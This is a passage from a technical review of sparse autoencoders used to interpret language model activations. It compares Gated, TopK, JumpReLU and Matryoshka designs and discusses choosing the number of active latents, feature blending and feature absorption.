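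Cunningham and colleagues also found that a sparsity penalty can be too weak or too strong. They gave the language model Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is a name from earlier in the text. They then changed that name, copied latent values from the changed run into the original one, and measured how closely the original run's predictions came to match the changed run's. Sparse dictionaries needed fewer copied latents than principal component analysis did, but a dictionary trained with no penalty did not have this advantage. With stronger penalties, the predictions stayed further from those of the changed run, however many latents they copied.

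### Comparing methods at equal L0

Between April and July 2024, three papers used the sparsity-reconstruction curve, or a version that replaces reconstruction error with the model's prediction loss, as their main measure.

The first compared Gated SAEs with ordinary L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. To offset the extra compute that Gated SAEs need, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents. On Gemma-7B this meant 196,608 latents against 131,072. These are their results at layer 20 for pairs with similar L0 values:

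| Activations from | L1 SAE: L0 | L1 SAE: loss recovered | Gated SAE: L0 | Gated SAE: loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 27.8 | 97.15% | 28.0 | 98.53% |
| MLP output | 24.5 | 82.67% | 24.4 | 87.81% |
| Attention output | 25.1 | 82.96% | 22.8 | 88.20% |

The MLP is the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The small gain on the residual stream cuts the loss that the SAE fails to recover by almost half, and the gains at the other two sites cut it by about 30%. A Gated SAE recovered 97.14% of the loss on the residual stream with an L0 of 12.3, less than half the L0 that the L1 SAE needed.

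Gated SAEs had the better curve at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the residual stream and MLP sites in Gemma-7B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that removing the L1 SAEs' many weakly active latents after training might close part of the gap. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that training an L1 SAE with a weak penalty and then keeping only its largest latents sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty. The curve thus measures both how well a method chooses its active latents and how good its dictionary is.

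Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, compared TopK with L1 SAEs, Gated SAEs and ProLU, an earlier design with a learned threshold. On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents and at the same L0, TopK had lower reconstruction error than L1 SAEs and ProLU, and about the same as Gated SAEs. With 131,072 latents, it preserved the model's predictions better than all three. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over L1 SAEs in reconstruction error also grew with the number of latents. The results on GPT-4 were consistent with these, although the researchers were less confident in those runs.

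The loss-recovered score can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

JumpReLU was the last of these architectures, and its gains were smaller. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, at the residual stream, MLP output and attention output. JumpReLU SAEs consistently preserved the model's predictions better than Gated SAEs and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement", partly because it also takes less compute to train.

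Some of this improvement may come with a loss of interpretability, which the curve does not measure. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries contained more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated dictionaries, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They never made up more than 0.06% of a dictionary, or about 78 latents. But 78 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens add 7.8 to L0, which is a lot when L0 is below 100. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that removing these latents might move JumpReLU's curve back towards the Gated SAE curve.

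### Checking the latents themselves

A better curve would be of little use if the new latents were harder to understand, so the Gated SAE paper also tested whether they were. People rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which design each came from. The analysis scored these ratings 2, 1 and 0 and compared pairs with the same model, layer, site and rater.

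Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The test of whether they were more interpretable gave $p = 0.060$, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasonably concluded only that Gated latents were at least comparable in interpretability. That is enough for the free-choice view, which requires only that a method that improves the curve does not make the latents less interpretable.

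The study in the JumpReLU paper covered 81 SAEs of three designs, at three sites in each of three layers, with L0 values as close as possible to 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, for 405 ratings in total. The three designs received similar ratings. A larger study used Google's Gemini Flash to compute automated interpretability scores for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The average correlations differed only slightly between designs, and the variation within each design was much larger.

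These tests support the claim that designs with better curves do not produce less readable latents, but they give much less support to the claim that all reasonable L0 values are equally good. The main results group the ratings by design, which combines dictionaries with very different L0 values. With only five rated latents per SAE, a comparison between individual sparsity levels would have been weak anyway. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also say it is unclear how well their interpretability measures track what makes an SAE useful in practice.

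Gao and colleagues systematically varied the number of active latents and the width, using GPT-2 small, and measured quality in several ways. One was sparse probing with a single latent on 61 classification tasks. Another used Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that describes a latent by the short token patterns that activate it. They measured how many of the latent's activations these patterns predicted and how often the patterns predicted activations that did not occur.

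A third measure asked how widely the effects of a latent spread. The researchers removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the model's score for every possible token at 16 positions. If $v$ is the list of these $N$ changes, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\sum_i |v_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}\right)^2$$

The measure equals 1 if every score changes by the same amount, and $1/N$ if only one score changes. It was between 10% and 14% for the SAE latents and 60% for individual coordinates of the residual stream. A lower value is better if the model's computations are sparse, which is a hypothesis.

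| Measure | Effect of more latents in total | Effect of more active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels from one latent | Generally better | Better at first, then worse |
| Describing latents by token patterns | Generally better | Worse |
| Limiting the spread of effects | Generally better | Better at first, then worse |

The trends in the last column broke down at $k = 512$, where the number of active latents approached the model's 768 dimensions and many latents fired on a large share of tokens. Below that, some measures improved with larger $k$ and others with smaller $k$. This fits the idea that no single L0 is best for everything, but the choice of L0 still matters because each measure changed with it.

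On these checks, at equal width and similar L0, the token patterns for TopK latents caught over 1.5 times as many of the latents' activations as the patterns for L1 SAEs did, with at least 0.9 times the precision. This supports the yardstick better than the human ratings do, because the method with the better curve also had latents that were easier to describe.

### Releasing several sparsity levels

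If sparsity is the user's choice, it is natural for a trainer to offer several levels. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) did this for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*. Their main release contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, covering every layer of the 2B and 9B models and some layers of the 27B model. Counting the versions at different sparsity levels, there are over 2,000, or roughly five for each. They obtained the levels by varying $\lambda$, so the L0 values differ between sites. At layer 20 of the 9B model's residual stream, for example, $\lambda = 0.0006$ gave an L0 of about 50.

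Offering a choice of sparsity levels takes a lot of compute and storage. The project used over 20% as much compute as the training of GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which let them retrain SAEs at new sparsity settings without running the language model again. They did not recommend one level as correct, and noted that researchers had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

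He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar suite for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. For the 1.7B model, they trained JumpReLU SAEs with L0 targets of 80 and 160, each at two widths. They used only the target of 80 for the 4B model and only 160 for the 8B model, so users can't choose the sparsity for those two models.

A trainer can aim for an L0 in this way without searching for $\lambda$. The JumpReLU paper gives a version of the penalty that does so:

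$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the number of active latents equals the target, $\lambda$ when it is twice the target, and $\lambda/4$ when it is half.

Even with a choice of sparsity levels, users have to decide which kind of error matters to them. On the Qwen3 1.7B model, raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. Similarly, Lieberum and colleagues found that the share of unexplained variance was about the same at every site, but errors in the residual stream hurt the model's predictions more, probably because all later layers depend on it.

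One dictionary can also work at several sparsity levels. Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents that TopK SAEs could use after training. As this number increased, the error kept falling until slightly above the $k$ used in training, then became much larger. They fixed this by training the SAE to reconstruct activations with both $k$ and $4k$ latents, giving the $4k$ reconstruction an eighth as much weight in the loss. The resulting SAE worked across the whole range they tested, although it was slightly worse at $k$ than an ordinary TopK SAE.

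### A perfect score for a useless dictionary

The lookup table described earlier, with unlimited width and an L0 of 1, is the clearest counterexample to the yardstick because it would have the best possible curve. Gao and colleagues raise this case in the same paper that ranks methods by their curves. They say the real goal is to find features that are useful in applications, which is why they added the other measures.

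No real dictionary could come close to this limit if activations pointed in every direction equally often. For one latent to reconstruct an activation with at most 10% squared error, its direction must lie within about 18 degrees of the activation's. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, covering every direction that closely would take more than $10^{380}$ latents. Real activations are much less evenly spread, but a dictionary of 131,072 latents is still far from a complete lookup table.

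A milder version of the problem needs only one extra latent, such as the blend of two concepts in the earlier three-direction example. Comparing methods at equal width does not rule this out, because one method may use more of its latents for blends than another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs learn such blends at ordinary widths when L0 is too low, and that these SAEs then score better on the curve.

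## The view that there is a correct number of active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong* (released in 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of features actually active in an activation. An SAE with a lower L0 blends correlated features into its latents, and an SAE with a much higher L0 also blends features, but less systematically. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. If they are right, the choice of L0 affects what each latent means as well as how many latents a reader must examine.

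### Why a short code rewards blending

A two-feature example shows the mechanism. Let the features' directions be perpendicular unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$. A third of inputs contain only the first feature, a third only the second, and a third both, so the true L0 is 4/3. The SAE has two latents, but only one may be active on each input. The active latent's value is the input's projection onto that latent's direction, which gives the smallest error a single latent can achieve.

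If the dictionary contains the true directions, the error is zero whenever one feature appears alone. When both appear, the reconstruction omits one of them and the error is 1. The mean error is therefore 1/3.

Now tilt the first latent by an angle $\theta$ towards $f_2$ and leave the second latent alone. Inputs with only the first feature now have an error of $\sin^2\theta$. Inputs with both features have an error of $1 - \sin 2\theta$, because the tilted latent captures part of each. The mean error is

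$$E(\theta) = \frac{\sin^2\theta + 1 - \sin 2\theta}{3}$$

| Tilt | Error, first feature alone | Error, second feature alone | Error, both features | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 15° | 0.07 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.189 |
| 32° | 0.28 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.127 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

The mean error is lowest at a tilt of about 32 degrees, where $\tan 2\theta = 2$. This tilt cuts the error by more than 60%, but the first latent no longer represents the first feature. Its direction is a compromise between the first feature alone and the two features together.

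The tilt depends on how often the features occur together. If the first feature appears alone with probability $P_1$ and alongside the second with probability $P_{12}$, the best tilt satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{12}/P_1$. Any overlap produces some tilt, but it is only about half a degree if $P_{12}$ is a hundredth of $P_1$.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a similar result for two features and then extend it to any number. Suppose that at most $k$ latents can fire, and that on some inputs latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but has no active latent. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If latent $i$ tilts towards $f_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the mean error changes at the rate

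$$\left.\frac{dE}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

The strengths are positive, so the rate is negative and a small tilt lowers the error. The tilt adds error on other inputs, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts from it will move away.

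### Training below the true L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment uses the five-feature set-up mentioned earlier, with a true L0 of 2. The features are perpendicular, and the first has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, which can have a fractional L0 because they fix only the average number of active latents. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. At 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another's features. They had initialized this SAE with the true dictionary, so poor initialization can't explain the result.

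When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the four correlations negative instead, the same four latents picked up a *negative* component of the first feature. The researchers consider this case especially harmful because unrelated topics in language tend to exclude each other. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of a Harry Potter feature. The blending grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the true features. With no correlation, the researchers saw no blending.

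This last finding doesn't quite fit the theorem, which predicts a positive tilt towards any feature that lacks an active latent. In the two-feature case above, the tilt is positive even though the features are negatively correlated. They occur together on 1/3 of inputs, while independent features with the same frequencies would do so on 4/9. The difference is probably due to the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the theorem leaves out. A trained SAE can use the offset to add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction. Each latent then only has to correct that average, upwards if its own feature tends to occur with the missing one and downwards if the two tend to occur separately.

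A larger experiment used 50 features, some common and some rare, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it again learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a blend of features, and the latents for the most common features were worst affected. At 18, some latents were blends but many were correct.

An SAE built directly from the 50 true directions and limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE, with its blended latents, had an error of 2.73. A method that found the true dictionary would therefore look much worse on a sparsity-reconstruction curve than one that did not. This is a serious problem for the free-choice view's use of that curve to compare SAEs, but it arises only below the true L0 of 11. At 11, the trained and true dictionaries are the same.

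People who want short codes could still avoid blends by training at the correct L0 and then looking at only the strongest few latents on each input. In the toy model, this gives the larger error of 4.88 but keeps every direction correct. On real activations it may not reduce accuracy, since dictionaries trained at a high L0 often gave the better short codes in the Gated SAE test described earlier. However, that test was not a clean comparison, and the toy model suggests that dictionaries trained for short codes should produce better ones.

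### Training above the true L0

Too high an L0 causes a different problem. Suppose the two features are the same as before, but both latents can be active on every input. Suppose also that the first latent's direction, $d_1$, leans 10 degrees away from the second feature, and the second latent's direction, $d_2$, leans 10 degrees away from the first. The first feature is then $1.05\,d_1 + 0.18\,d_2$, and positive combinations of the two directions also reconstruct the other inputs exactly. This dictionary and the true one both have zero error, so minimising reconstruction error cannot distinguish between them.

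Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary when L0 is set below its true value. When L0 is set higher, training can reach the correct dictionary but may settle on another that reconstructs equally well. This would explain why many latents survived at an L0 of 18 and none did at 5.

Another experiment supports this account. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data, moving L0 gradually to 11 over 25,000 steps and keeping it there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features. One that started at 2 still had many wrong latents, probably because blends learned at a low L0 are a local minimum that is hard to leave. When the right L0 is unknown, it is therefore better to start high and lower it than to start low and raise it.

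Other synthetic studies also find harm from too many active latents. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) used data with 128 features and counted a feature as recovered if a latent's direction matched it with an alignment of at least 0.9. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that TopK recovered 98.4% of the features at $k = 20$ but only 23.4% at $k = 50$. Two settings are not enough to show where the best $k$ lies.

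In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested more settings on a much smaller model, which compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations, with three runs per setting, and counted how many of the 22 features closely matched a dictionary direction.

| $k$ | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
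|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

The reconstruction error fell by a factor of more than 30 while recovery dropped sharply. At $k = 9$ and $k = 13$, the SAE could use more latents than the activations had dimensions, so it could reconstruct them well even with a poor dictionary. The recovery figures also measure only whether the latents' directions match the features, not when the latents fire. In a well-trained SAE, Bal found that 2 of the 22 matching latents never fired when their feature was present.

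These results cast doubt on the idea that the correct setting is the average number of active features. Each of Bal's features is present on 5% of inputs, so an average input contains only 1.1 of the 22 well-represented ones. Yet $k = 4$ recovered them all, probably because TopK's fixed $k$ has to be large enough for inputs with more features than average. Fewer than one input in 200 has more than four of the 22 features. The theorem's condition likewise holds if any input has more than $k$ active features, even when the average is below $k$. For TopK, then, the right $k$ may be well above the true L0. The average is a more sensible target for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which let the number of active latents vary between inputs. Bal did not test values below 4, so the results do not show how far $k$ could fall before recovery got worse.

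The right L0 does not guarantee the right features either, and is at best one of several conditions for recovering them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, trained on synthetic data that also had 20 active features on average. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a design that trains nested dictionaries of several sizes) explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data, so the task was possible. A theoretical paper, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, similarly concludes that SAEs generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

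### Estimating the correct L0 from the dictionary

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of blending in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should overlap more than they otherwise would. The score, which the researchers call decoder pairwise cosine similarity, takes four steps:

1. Scale every dictionary direction to length 1.
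2. Take the inner product of each pair of directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them.
3. Drop the sign, so that negative overlaps count as much as positive ones.
4. Average over all pairs.

For a dictionary with $m$ latents and directions $d_i$ of length 1, this gives

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

In the two-feature case, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the true dictionary and 0.53 for the dictionary with a 32-degree tilt. If two otherwise perpendicular latents each have a component of 0.3 along a shared third feature, their overlap is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. The trainer calculates $c_{\text{dec}}$ for SAEs trained at many L0 values and looks for the lowest value of $c_{\text{dec}}$.

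On the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the features had only 40 dimensions and so had to overlap. Overlap between the true features raises the score even for a perfect dictionary, so in a real model the lowest score will not be zero. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b's residual stream, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017.

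The second check, the decoder projection, compares the dictionary with activations instead of with itself. It takes the inner product of each activation in a training sample with every dictionary direction, whether or not the latent fired, and plots how often each value occurs. Since most features are absent from any one input, an unblended latent should usually have a projection near zero. For a blended latent, the other features in the blend also contribute to the projection, which spreads the values on both sides of zero. In the two-feature case, an input with only $f_2$ has a projection of 0 on the true first direction and 0.53 on the tilted one.

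Both checks detect overlap, which is not always an error. Two related concepts may have similar directions in the model itself, and a correct dictionary should then contain that overlap. Also, the proof that blending raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ covers only errors in which several latents contain part of the same extra feature.

### When the penalty finds the right L0 by itself

JumpReLU SAEs provided a further hint that L0 has a correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the 50-feature data with many values of the penalty strength $\lambda$. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of $\lambda$ instead of changing steadily, and the overlap score was again lowest when L0 was near 11.

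The researchers credit a training method that Anthropic developed for JumpReLU SAEs. The data probably helped too, because each toy feature is either absent or present at a substantial strength. Suppose active features have coefficients near 1 and absent ones near 0. If the directions are perpendicular and the penalty is on the number of active latents, the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, as derived earlier. Every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 then selects the same latents, so every $\lambda$ from 0.09 to 0.49 gives the same L0.

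A similar plateau in a real model would be good evidence for a true L0, because it would indicate a gap between present and absent features. The L1 sweep on Gemma-7B described earlier had no plateau, but it used a different penalty and only six values of $\lambda$, so it is weak evidence against a gap.

### An elbow near 200 on real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Google's Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. They trained three copies at each L0, each on 500 million tokens. To check the overlap score against human labels, they compared it with sparse probing results on more than 100 tasks.

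On Llama, the overlap score had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. On Gemma, it was almost flat over a long range of higher L0 values, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. In both models, the score had an elbow near an L0 of 200, below which it rose sharply, and sparse probing worked best around the same point.

A separate set of SAEs on Gemma's layer 12 gave similar results. Overlap was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between about 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. The elbow again roughly matched the L0 with the best probing results. A poor L0 made the SAEs only somewhat worse at probing, though. With 16 latents per probe, the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that reflects both false alarms and misses) were all roughly between 0.78 and 0.84.

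The researchers also checked the L0 of public SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring them, and found that most were below 100. They base their claim that most SAEs have too low an L0 on this finding. An L0 near 200 is also above the range of 50 to 150 sometimes recommended for general use. But their estimate comes from a few layers of two small models, while the public SAEs cover other models, layers and widths. The evidence that an L0 below 100 is too low is reasonably good for Gemma-2-2b and much weaker for the rest.

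If the claim is right, it could explain some disappointing results from steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding a blended direction would strengthen several features at once, perhaps in combinations the model doesn't normally represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this explanation but don't test it.

### One L0 for latents with different needs

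The flat region in Gemma's curve limits what the overlap score can do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the score is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than at finding an exact optimum. Choosing the elbow instead of the minimum also makes the method less objective, since they prefer the elbow partly because it matches the best probing performance. They recommend using the score alongside tests such as sparse probing where labelled data exist. The score may be most useful for models of biological or chemical data, which often lack such labels.

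Projections at Gemma's layer 12 may partly explain the flat region. At L0 values of 10 and 2,000, the projections were widely spread around zero, as expected for blended latents. At 200 they were much closer to zero. At 750 they were closer still, but the distribution also had a large hump at high values. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues give a reason to think this can happen. A latent reliably learned a single feature when it fired as often as the feature occurred. Suppose one feature is present on 10% of inputs and another on 30%. Two latents that each fire on 20% of inputs contribute the correct total of 0.4 to L0, but neither fires at the right rate. Correct firing rates guarantee a correct L0 but are not required for it.

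The training method Group Bias Adaptation adjusts how often different groups of latents fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that it recovered every feature in a synthetic test when the groups covered the features' actual frequencies, but only 3.9% of them when the assumed frequencies were wrong. Using the method therefore requires choosing a suitable range of frequencies instead of a single L0.

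JumpReLU's use of a separate threshold for each latent may have a similar benefit. BatchTopK uses one threshold for all latents after training. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing, and their overlap scores rose much less.

Finding the elbow also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training an SAE at each candidate L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to avoid this by adjusting L0 during training. Every 100 steps, their method changed L0 slightly and measured whether the overlap score rose or fell. It worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models. The score is noisy, responds to a change in L0 only after a delay and barely changes just above the right value, so the search can easily overshoot. An SAE may not recover after training for a period at too low an L0.

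### Whether a real model has a true L0

The toy models have a true L0 because their designers decide when each feature is present. A real activation may contain features at every strength. Suppose its coefficients are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Three features are active if the cutoff is 0.3, and five if it is 0.1. Without a gap between strong and negligible features, the true L0 depends on the choice of cutoff.

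The number also depends on what is treated as one feature. In the earlier "Canada" example, the model might have one direction that covers both "country" and "North America" instead of two. Some concepts do not fit a single direction, such as those that language models represent as circles, which take up two dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limit their argument to features that are single directions.

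They do allow the correct L0 to depend on the dictionary's width as well as the data. When they trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, they took the correct value to be 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. The overlap score was lowest near that value, although the latents still blended some features because the dictionary was too narrow. On real models, the estimate of about 200 should therefore change with the width, the layer and the training text.

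The toy experiments probably also exaggerate how badly a low L0 damages a real dictionary. In the five-feature model, the latents became almost unrecognisable when L0 was 15% below its true value. If the correct L0 for real models is often near 200, many public SAEs are more than 50% below it, yet people can still interpret many of their latents. Real features are much rarer than the toy ones, so any given pair will usually occur together less often and cause less blending. But a real activation may contain many features that have no active latent, and if a latent tilts slightly towards each of many such features, its direction could still become noisy.

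The strongest evidence for a true L0 would be several unrelated measures that all gave the same value. So far, the overlap score and sparse probing roughly agree. But in Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, described earlier, different measures were best at different values of $k$. The peak near 200 may therefore show only which L0 is best for probing those layers, not how many features are active in the model.

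## The view that sparsity is the wrong objective

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept sparsity as a training goal and try to correct its level. Other researchers think the goal itself is wrong, because an SAE can often activate fewer latents by distorting the concepts those latents represent. Some change the loss, or count something other than active latents. In late 2026, others argued that a language model's own neurons are readable enough that a learned dictionary is unnecessary.

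### A shorter code with no added error

The simplest distortion involves a general feature, such as "starts with S", and a specific one that never occurs without it, such as "short". Let the perpendicular unit vectors $g$ and $s$ be their respective directions. The activation for "short" is then $g + s$.

Reconstructing this activation takes both latents in a dictionary with one latent per feature, but only one latent if the dictionary replaces $s$ with the merged direction $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1.

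| Code for "short" | Latent values | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate latents | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One merged latent | $\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ | 0 |

The general latent must now stay off for "short" and still fire for other words that start with S. A linear encoder can do this with the direction $g - s$, which gives 1 for an activation of $g$ and 0 for $g + s$.

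Suppose the general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. Merging lowers the average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average L1 from 0.30 to about 0.27. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the merged one has the lower loss at every positive $\lambda$, though the difference shrinks as $\lambda$ gets smaller.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption. It differs from the blending in the previous section, which reduces an error that exists only because too few latents can fire. Absorption can lower the training loss even when reconstruction is already perfect, so the correct L0 does not prevent it.

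The claim that sparsity favors merging features at any setting needs two qualifications. First, TopK has no sparsity penalty, so it favors merging only when the limit on active latents is tight and the freed place can go to another feature. If $k$ is large enough for every feature present, the merged and unmerged dictionaries do equally well. Second, merging adds no reconstruction error only if the two features keep the same ratio of strengths. If the ratio varies, the merged latent leaves some error, and when the penalty is weak enough, the reduction in penalty from merging no longer offsets that error.

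Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE on four perpendicular features with the same frequencies as above, one present on 25% of inputs and three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, without changing how often it occurred. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent took on a mixture of the two features' directions. The latents for the other two features remained correct.

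### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words. They showed the model a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on whole activations, then found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the classifier's.

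No Gemma Scope SAE had latents that detected first letters as well as the classifiers did. Latents in sparser SAEs rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many words, while latents in denser SAEs missed fewer words but fired on the wrong letter more often. Average F1 scores were highest at an L0 near 25–50 in the first half of the model's layers and near 50–100 in the second half. Both ranges are well below the elbow near 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found in some layers of the same model. But the results varied by letter, and Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from them.

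One SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent that fired on variants of "short" was active instead. This second latent had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the direction of the classifier for words starting with S, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

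To test whether the model used this component, the researchers then measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent changed this measure far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model's information about the first letter therefore passed through a latent that a reader would have labelled "short".

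Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or L0 at best reduced it without eliminating it. *Tree SAE* (2026), which reuses their test, describes the measure as picking the latents that best detect a letter and counting the cases they miss. A latent can miss a word for reasons other than absorption, so the experiment on "short" is stronger evidence of absorption than a count of misses.

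These gaps matter most when someone uses a latent as a detector. A latent for deceptive text might look reliable in every example a researcher reads and still fail on cases where a more specific latent activates instead. Ordinary feature splitting is less of a problem. For instance, one SAE had separate latents for words starting with "l" and "L", but a researcher can easily find both.

### Nested losses as a remedy

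Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, remove much of the reward for absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest uses only the first latents, the next adds more, and the largest uses all of them. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of nested sizes, the main part of the loss is

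$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

A general latent near the start of the order can no longer rely on a specific latent near the end, because the smaller dictionaries don't include the specific one. In the earlier example with features $g$ and $s$, if the nested sizes are 1 and 2 and the general latent comes first, the smaller dictionary contains only the general latent.

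| Dictionary | Mean error, first latent only | Mean error, both latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Merged latent for "short" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |

With absorption, the first latent is off for "short", so the small dictionary misses the whole activation, which has a squared length of 2. Without absorption, it misses only $s$. If each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$, the dictionary that keeps the features separate has the lower total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. If $\lambda$ were above 1, dropping features of this strength altogether would lower the loss, so any penalty weak enough to keep the features also gives a lower loss when they are separate.

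But the small dictionaries can bring back some of the feature mixing described in the previous section, because they have too few latents for all the features. In this example, the first latent can lower the small dictionary's error by tilting towards $s$. If its value is the activation's projection onto its direction, the combined loss is lowest at a tilt $\theta$ of about 7 degrees, where $\tan 2\theta = 0.05/0.20$.

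Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic features arranged in a tree, where each feature could occur only if its parent did. In an ordinary SAE with as many latents as features, parent latents switched off whenever a child feature was present. In a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, the parent latents stayed on, and the dictionary directions matched the true feature directions with only small overlaps.

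In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs and did better on several practical benchmarks, but they explained slightly less variance. They also take somewhat longer to train, and whoever trains them has to choose the nested sizes or a rule for sampling them.

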